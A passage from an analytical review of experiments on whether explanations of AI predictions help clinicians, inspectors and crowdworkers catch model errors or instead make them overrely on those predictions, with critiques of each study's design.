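The intensive-care doctors may simply have noticed that the advice was far from the dose they had just chosen. Choosing a dose before seeing the advice probably helped them, and an extreme dose is easier to recognise as wrong than a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia in an 85-year-old. These differences could explain why they resisted much of the bad advice while the clinicians reading X-rays lost so much accuracy.

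On average, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that only ask clinicians whether they liked an explanation.

### Ten clinicians with very different reactions

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of training images, such as those of a fetus at 30 weeks.

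| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |

The model's estimate clearly helped, but the explanation had no significant effect on average error or agreement. Participants' ratings of trust in the model did not change significantly either and, if anything, leaned towards distrust.

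Participants varied greatly in how their agreement with the model changed when they saw explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image, with or without explanations. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and some less, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, including their experience and their opinion of AI, predicted which. Errors tended to fall among those who found the explanations helpful. In the eye-tracking study, by contrast, doctors' ratings had no relationship with where they looked, although in a group of ten a correlation can depend on one or two people.

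Confidence rose at both steps. The increase with explanations was statistically detectable but only 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Everyone saw the explanations in the last stage, so some of the increase may reflect practice.

Nicolson and colleagues define overreliance as following the model when it was less accurate than the clinician, and underreliance as not following it when it was more accurate. With explanations, underreliance was more common. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so most participants would have done better to copy it. They were also estimating by eye, which their training had not prepared them to do. Ten people are too few to draw conclusions about clinicians' average response, but the swings in agreement are large enough to show that an average can describe an individual user poorly.

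### Sound advice with shuffled explanations

Clinicians who read explanations critically should respond differently to nonsensical and sensible ones. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with doctors in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*.

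The study's model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The explanations used a method related to SHAP values that also assigns credit to pairs of features, so it captures effects like the bonus for age and education in the income example. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients in three stages at least a week apart.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose with explanation |
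|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the experts' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the AI's dose and explanation than with no AI, but the change from adding the explanation to the dose, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not significant. The gain in accuracy came mostly from the four junior clinicians. Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident in their doses, though the senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed.

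For ten cases, the researchers then kept the AI's dose but replaced the explanation with one made by shuffling features and their contributions. Experts removed any items that might be medically plausible. The clinicians did not know the explanations were false. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most noticeably for junior clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians took in the content of the explanations. But eight clinicians and ten cases are far too few to rely on, and the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who spotted the nonsense and sensibly became less confident would also count as having benefited less. The experiment also differs from that of Jabbour and colleagues, who showed clinicians misleading predictions with heatmaps that exposed the problem. Here, the clinicians saw useful doses with false explanations.

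In the insulin study, doctors had helped to adjust the software that produced the ordinary explanations so that its output agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, the original explanation showed a combination of insulin and blood sugar lowering the recommended dose, which made no medical sense, and the adjusted version showed it raising the dose. Experts judged 74.3% of the adjusted items fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they were comparing the explanations with medical knowledge, not with the model, so their ratings measure plausibility. If the model had learned something wrong about blood sugar, an explanation adjusted in this way could hide the error from clinicians.

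### High agreement without a control group

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and a model's prediction of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. Five of the ten predictions were wrong. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of them.

The ten clinicians made 100 judgments, 50 of them about wrong predictions, and agreed with the prediction 86 times. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

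Each prediction came with three explanations. One was a Bayesian network, a glass-box model that links features through probabilities. The other two, SHAP values and a small decision tree fitted around the patient's case, were post hoc explanations of a black-box model. Both had high fidelity, with SHAP matching the black box on 100% of the study's cases and the tree on 96%. This did not protect the clinicians against the model's mistakes, because an explanation can match a wrong prediction perfectly.

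Bergomi and colleagues interpret the 86% as a sign that clinicians relied too much on the predictions and explanations. Overreliance on the predictions is plausible, but nobody reviewed the patients without explanations, so the explanations' contribution is unknown. The clinicians also didn't record their own decisions first, so in some cases they may have agreed with the model without relying on it.

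Other features of the design may have increased agreement. Every clinician saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, so the model had a perfect record when its mistakes began. Interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that the wrong predictions concerned harder, borderline patients. Predictions counted as wrong if they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so a clinician who agreed with one was disagreeing with a colleague's decision, which could itself have been mistaken.

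More experienced clinicians tended to agree with the model more often. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80% of predictions, less than the others, but the two who were sceptical of AI agreed with 90%. The sample had only ten clinicians, so these patterns are at most ideas to test in a larger study.

### What the systematic reviews found about trust

Two systematic reviews, which search the literature by a fixed procedure, cover more of the evidence. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies published by March 2023, so it does not include the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which appeared nine months later. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust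 depending on how clear and coherent they were.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed a study of 41 medical practitioners, who were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations. The explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. This comes closer to showing that explanations increase overreliance than anything in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker because the study relied on self-reports and interviews.

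*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies found up to November 2025. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies tested safety directly, for example by deliberately including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to slow readers down or make them weigh alternatives, such as by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

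Like Jabbour and colleagues, the better studies in this review generally found that heatmaps add little to a prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons grading brain tumours were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. When 45 emergency physicians used a model with heatmaps on real patients, they did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. The review discusses this experiment separately because the experimenters had designed the explanations by hand.

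The review also covers a study of 27 ophthalmologists, who often thought they understood an explanation better than they did.

The review counts two studies as finding harm. One, by Bergomi and colleagues, had no group without explanations, so it can't show that explanations caused harm. The other is stronger evidence, because its 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the AI's explanations grew more detailed. The eye-tracking study was too small to demonstrate that doctors don't pay more attention to explanations when advice is unsafe, though the review says it did.

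Papers on medical AI can easily misreport an explanation's failure to help as a harm, or the reverse. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants and say that explanations did not protect clinicians from poor recommendations. Nicolson and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment, but say that explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

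The evidence in both reviews is poor. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated every study at moderate or moderate-to-high risk of bias. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% at high risk and only eight studies at low risk, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The median study had ten. The largest had 118 participants, but Ud Din and colleagues describe them as non-experts.

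The 2026 review omits the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, although that trial tested image explanations on clinicians. The trial had 457 participants, more than half as many as the review's 51 studies combined (861). Including it would have added a large randomized experiment to the review's evidence on safety, which comes from six mostly small studies.

Two broader reviews suggest that explanations are not the main influence on how well clinicians work with AI. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared four commonly studied factors and found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and whether the AI was correct had more consistent effects than explainability and clinical expertise. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment with both right and wrong recommendations, in which clinicians given explanations did better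 overall than those without explanations at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones.

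## Experts who caught more AI errors with explanations

Factory workers are the clearest case of experts catching more of a model's mistakes with an explanation tool. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report two similar experiments, one with Siemens factory workers and one with US radiologists. They randomly assigned people to see either a model's score alone or the score and a heatmap. The heatmaps made both groups more accurate, but only the factory workers overruled more of the model's wrong outputs.

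### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The 48 factory workers had almost 14 years of experience on average. Each judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The model scored each board from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. The heatmap marked places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The 113 radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays with a similar score and heatmap. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lung lesion.

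| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed right outputs | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong outputs | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on faulty items and accuracy on sound ones, so someone who approves everything scores 50%. With heatmaps, it rose by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). The heatmaps did not slow either group down.

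Among the workers, overreliance fell from 13.6% without heatmaps to 3.1% with them. Judging by the published percentages, the model was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, and workers accepted 15 of 110 wrong outputs without heatmaps and 4 of 130 with them. The difference is clear, but another set of five mistakes might have been harder to spot.

The radiologists' overreliance instead rose from 42.3% to 49.2%. The paper reports no test of this change, which depends on only five wrong outputs, so it may be chance. Still, nothing suggests that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the model's errors, though they did help with false alarms. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the lesion-free scans with heatmaps and 68% without them, or four more correct answers per 50 scans. This is useful because each false alarm could send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

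Neither experiment included people working without AI, so the results don't show how much better the experts did than they would have done alone. The workers' improvement with heatmaps had little to do with their experience. When Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit-board task to people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they raised the workers'. People with no factory experience can often see that a part is missing once a heatmap shows them where to look.

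A later study found a smaller gain among doctors. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The team had trained their model on dermatologists' annotations, so it pointed out features that dermatologists use. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But everyone saw the images without explanations first, so a second look could account for some of the gain.

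### When checking costs less than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that explanations reduce overreliance on some tasks and not on others because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the reward for getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they have no reason to check it. This resembles satisficing, with the addition that people put in more effort when they have more to gain.

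The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) and made no difference in small ones (10 by 10), as the team had predicted. The team had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, even in large mazes, presumably because following them across the grid was tedious.

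An invented example shows how the account works. A correct answer earns 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer is worth 8 points on average. In an easy maze, solving takes 1 point of effort, checking a highlighted path takes 1 and checking written directions takes 2. In a hard maze, the efforts are 4, 1 and 3. One time in five, a person who checks finds a mistake and must then solve the maze. Checking the highlighted path in the hard maze is therefore worth 10 − 1 − (0.2 × 4) = 8.2 points.

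| | Easy maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, 30-point reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Solve the maze alone | 9 | 6 | 26 |
| Check a highlighted path | 8.8 | 8.2 | 28.2 |
| Check written directions | 7.8 | 6.2 | 26.2 |

In the easy maze, people do best by solving it themselves, so an explanation doesn't change the best choice. In the hard maze, they should accept the AI's answer unless they have a highlighted path. With a reward of 30 points, accepting the answer without checking it becomes the worst choice. This fits the fourth experiment, in which people over-relied on the AI less when they earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

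In general, checking is better than accepting when

(1 − p) × (R − s) > c

where p is the chance that the AI is right, R is the reward, s is the effort of solving the task and c is the effort of checking. If the AI in the hard maze were right 95% of the time, the left side would be 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, less than the checking cost of 1. People would then stop checking, and the remaining errors would get through. A more accurate model can therefore increase overreliance without anyone behaving foolishly.

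In the fifth experiment, people gave up part of their payment to get help from the AI, and they gave up more when the explanations were easier to read. The sums were tiny. People valued highlighted paths at about two cents more per maze than written ones.

Overreliance fell to zero when the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, but this result was exploratory and only 15 people saw that version. The software also had to know where the AI had gone wrong, and it would make more sense for a developer with such software to correct the answer. The explanations were flawless records of the AI's route, whereas most real explanation tools give only a partial account of why a model produced its output.

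### Explanations that let people verify an answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify that the AI's answer is correct. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions share a colour can take very long, but checking a finished map is quick.

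Most explanations describe how a model reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If a model wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the highlight may accurately show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to learn that the critic hated the film. Fok and Weld see two common obstacles to checking an answer from its explanation. A model can be wrong for a reason that sounds good, or it can be right for a bad reason, in which case the reader may reject a correct answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

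Even a good explanation may let users check only part of an AI's answer. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit may still be reachable another way. A heatmap of a circuit board can lead a worker to a suspected defect, but it offers little help in finding one the model missed.

On this view, an explanation can be useful without faithfully describing how the model reached its answer. If a person reaches an answer by intuition and then writes a valid proof, the proof misdescribes their thinking but still lets others check the answer. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. They accept that a faithful explanation may be useful for debugging a model or predicting how it will behave on new data.

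To support their argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 published results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The two groups differ sharply, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public. A stronger test would have independent judges classify the explanations before seeing how people performed.

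### Source documents and written explanations

If verification is what matters, people who can see the evidence should gain little from a written explanation that only argues for the AI's verdict. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues partly tests this. Its 208 participants, recruited online, each judged eight claims and could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw why the AI was uncertain. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

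| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. The gap between how often they used right and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 percentage points in every group. Written explanations therefore did not detectably raise or lower overreliance, even though people who had them opened fewer documents.

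Fok and Weld would predict this result for the explanations, but it does little to show whether the evidence helped, because every participant could open the documents. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept overreliance down, and participants named it as the information they used most. Confirming that would require a group with no documents. People without explanations usually opened every document and still relied on more than a third of the wrong verdicts, so being able to check a verdict does not guarantee that people will catch an error.

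A 2025 experiment gives similar evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less overreliance. But Warren and colleagues note that participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may have worked partly because the sources looked reputable, which is a problem for the verification theory. A link to a reputable website could just as easily reassure someone about a wrong answer.

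*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) introduces a measure of whether a language model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper reports that improving justifications on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject. That agrees with the fact-checking result, since a more fluent argument gives the reader nothing new to check.

### A defence of post hoc explanations in medicine

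Hatherley and colleagues draw on the radiologist and maze experiments to defend post hoc explanations. They argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. It can help doctors predict how a model's output would change with its input, make doctors more accurate, and help them justify a decision when combined with information about how the developers built and tested the model. They add that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and patients rely on them anyway.

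They concede that post hoc explanations are approximations, can be biased and can encourage overreliance, and they reject the idea that any one tool could solve the problem of unreadable models. Their proposed remedies include making doctors wait thirty seconds or record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, and showing several explanations instead of one.

The argument about accuracy is sound, because the radiologists did improve. But Hatherley and colleagues also write that heatmaps helped "clinician-AI teams" because experts were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. They quote a general statement by Senoner and colleagues that is true of the factory workers but not of the radiologists, who overruled fewer wrong predictions. Their other evidence for reduced overreliance, the maze study, involved no clinicians. The defence therefore supports using heatmaps to reduce false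 alarms more than using them as a safeguard against a model's mistakes.

The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question or request the test result behind an opinion, but can't do either with a heatmap.

### Why the same kind of tool helps with some tasks

The table compares tasks where explanations helped people reject wrong outputs with tasks where they did not. "Isolated" means the researchers did not build a pattern into the errors.

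| Task | Could people see the error? | Did they know what a right answer looks like? | Errors | Wrong outputs with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Yes, on the board | Yes | Isolated | Accepted less often |
| Large mazes | Yes, where the path crossed a wall | Yes | Isolated | Accepted less often |
| Lung lesions | Sometimes | Yes | Isolated | Not accepted less often |
| Fact-checking | After reading the documents | Partly | Isolated | No clear change |
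| Biased model of respiratory failure | Only through clues in the heatmap | Yes | Systematic | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Bail model | No, the outcome was in the future | No | Systematic | Not measured |

Whether people could see the error seems to matter most. Radiologists know what a lesion looks like, yet they accepted about half of the model's wrong outputs when shown heatmaps. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) similarly reports that physicians trusted about 50% of false AI diagnoses across all the explanation types it tested, and that heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. A missing component is usually clear once a heatmap draws attention to it, but a small shadow on an X-ray can remain ambiguous.

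A radiologist also can't safely judge the answer by how sensible the heatmap looks. With one of Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray models, findings whose heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the American hospital where the model was trained, after allowing for the model's confidence. When they moved the model to hospitals in Hanoi, such findings were more often right. A doctor who learned which heatmaps to trust in one place could be misled in the other.

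*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Experts may already know where to look, so an explanation saves them less effort. People need enough knowledge to recognise a right answer, but beyond that point, explanations may help less as expertise grows.

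Systematic errors could be easier to catch than isolated ones. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers, who know that automatic exposure fails in snow and override it there. But photographers see the spoiled pictures and can learn from them. The clinicians who used the biased model had little chance to learn from its mistakes, and a judge may not find out for months whether a released defendant reoffended.

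These experiments differ in many other ways, including the participants, the stakes and the quality of the explanations, and none varied the three conditions separately. One useful test would be to give the same inspectors two models with equal error rates, one that misses scattered defects and one that always misses the same component, and compare how many errors the inspectors catch with and without heatmaps.

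## Crowdworker experiments and how far they carry to experts

Tightly controlled comparisons that test one condition at a time can take hundreds of participants, and few experts have time to take part. Researchers therefore often recruit crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small payments. These experiments provide some of the clearest evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong outputs, but it is less clear how much of that evidence applies to experts.

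### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 crowdworkers in four experiments to estimate what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see how it calculated a price. The predictions were almost identical in every version. The two-feature model was a glass-box model with a short formula:

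price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to see whether people would correct the model. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000. This is almost certainly too high, because the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But for the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula generally stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The table gives this effect, calculated from the published test statistics, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers varied. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

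| Experiment | People compared | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | 0.01 (no clear effect) |
| 4 | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | 0.00 |

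In the first experiment, the effect was about $37,000 on a price of $1.5 million. The harm is modest but real, since it recurred in two further experiments. It did not appear when people made their own estimate first, or when they saw a message that the apartment was unusual. Both remedies would be easy to use at work.

The finding applies to a narrow kind of mistake. The researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but was priced at $1,190,000 by the two-feature model. People who saw a formula and people who didn't stayed about equally close to the model's price.

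On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to copy the model. Yet those who saw the simple formula followed their model no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. The formula group was slightly more confident in its model's predictions in the first experiment (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale), but in the second the difference was too small to detect.

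### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In most earlier experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so they could have done best by copying it. The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person.

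About 100 people did each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. The one-point difference, about 0.17 standard deviations, could easily be chance. No type of explanation clearly beat showing the AI's confidence on any task, even when one of the researchers wrote the explanations.

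This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to distrust it. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which would have helped them learn this.

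The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 LSAT questions, and the paper reports no significance test of the split between right and wrong answers. Different mistakes might have produced a different pattern, as the book reviews show.

The AI's confidence was also an unusually strong baseline in this experiment. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews had below-average confidence, so people could already see where to be careful. People can also understand a beer review without highlighting, and *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which re-analysed the review data, found that the explanations contained little information about the right answer that people did not already have. By contrast, the paper found that all the explanations it examined from another study, on spotting deceptive text, reliably improved people's decisions.

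Newer evidence supports the main result. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. The explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not make people more accurate on average. People took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so rushing alone does not account for the extra agreement.

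### Used cars and advice that seems to agree with itself

An AI that combines several kinds of data, or modalities, could show what it concluded from each one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. All had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers. Each person judged 16 cars with recommendations from a language model that was right 75% of the time.

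One group saw only the overall recommendation. Other groups also saw written explanations, or separate recommendations based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, or both. Comparing the two columns before the last shows how well each group told right advice from wrong.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
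| Overall recommendation | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With separate recommendations | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

People with the fullest display made about five more correct decisions per hundred than those with the plainest, but they were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. They mostly agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Agreeing every time would have given them a score of 75%.

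Separate recommendations increased overreliance (the rate at which people followed wrong advice) from 58.1% to 64.2%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Written explanations made people follow right advice more often, with no clear change in overreliance (60.0% without them and 62.3% with them).

The increase came entirely from cars for which the photographs and specifications led to the same recommendation. Showing people this agreement raised overreliance on those cars from 62.5% to 75%. Showing people that the two recommendations conflicted had no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. Participants could not have discovered this because they received no feedback. In a real system, agreement might indicate accuracy, and it would then be reasonable to follow it.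 But both recommendations came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake.

Showing people an alternative answer may not solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), online participants answered questions on which a language model was especially unsure, including some about detecting deception. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. Nobody saw the two answers without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

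### When an artificial task gives a different answer

These experiments asked people to make a decision, but many others use a proxy task, such as guessing what the AI will answer, because it is quicker to set up. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal exceeded a certain percentage of fat.

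In the proxy task, 183 crowdworkers guessed the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and explanations. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Each person who saw explanations used both kinds.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
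| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: AI's answer guessed correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they followed the AI's mistakes 52% of the time when they saw those lists and 37% of the time when they saw similar meals. A designer who asked these users which explanation they liked would have chosen the worse one for catching errors, and one who measured how well people could guess the AI's answers would have seen no difference between the two.

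The experiment shows that researchers can't assume results from proxy tasks will carry over. It does not show that proxy tasks always mislead, because preferences in the proxy task happened to favour the better explanation. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which makes the reversal more credible.

Explanations improved overall accuracy from 68% with the AI's recommendation alone to 74%. However, only 19 people received recommendations without explanations, and the paper does not separate their results by whether the AI was right, so it can't show whether adding explanations raised or lowered overreliance.

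Whether a task counts as a proxy depends on whose work it represents. In the 2024 experiment, machine-learning practitioners answered questions about what a model had predicted and what would change its prediction. Those questions are a poor substitute for a doctor's decision about a patient, but close to the work of someone debugging or auditing a model. The warning about proxy tasks from Buçinca and colleagues therefore applies less to that experiment than to studies that use such questions to predict how well people will decide cases.

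Even asking people to think aloud can change the result. When 11 people did the real task this way, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations, though 11 people are too few to settle the matter. If they are right, this may be another reason why the data scientists at ING, who answered aloud, noticed the planted spike so often.

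### How crowdworkers differ from experts at work

A crowdworker experiment can overestimate or underestimate how much explanations mislead experts, because most of the differences between the experiment and expert use could raise or lower the estimate.

| Difference | How it could exaggerate the problem | How it could understate the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Crowdworkers often can't recognise a wrong output | Experts may be readier to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe |
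| Stakes | A mistake costs a crowdworker a few cents | Experts may fear blame for overruling a model that turns out to be right |
| Time | Crowdworkers earn more per hour if they hurry | A busy hospital may allow less time per case than an experiment |
| Repeated use | One short session is too little to learn a model's weaknesses | Months of good outputs may persuade experts to stop checking |
| Feedback | Without it, people can't learn when to distrust the model | Some experiments give instant answers that experts would wait months for |
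| Share of wrong outputs | More wrong outputs mean more chances for overreliance to lower accuracy | Frequent mistakes keep people alert, while rare ones may catch experts off guard |

The best direct comparison of people with different levels of knowledge comes from the circuit-board task, in which heatmaps helped people recruited online nearly as much as they helped factory workers. Results for lay people and experts would probably differ more on chest X-rays, where most lay people could not check the answer at all.

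Higher stakes should reduce overreliance, as larger rewards did in the maze experiments, but they don't guarantee that professionals will check a model's output. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers had the training and a strong professional reason to look up the cases.

How much people gain from agreeing more with an AI depends on how often it is wrong. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, 25% of the cars and 35% of the LSAT questions, while many tools used at work make far fewer mistakes. In the used-car study, the fullest display improved accuracy by about five points. If people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the study, the gain would have been almost eight points with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and less than one point with an AI that was right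 half the time.

People might not keep following advice at the same rate. Someone who has seen 200 good outputs in a row may check the next one less carefully, and a 15-minute experiment can't measure that.

### Few studies test explanations on people

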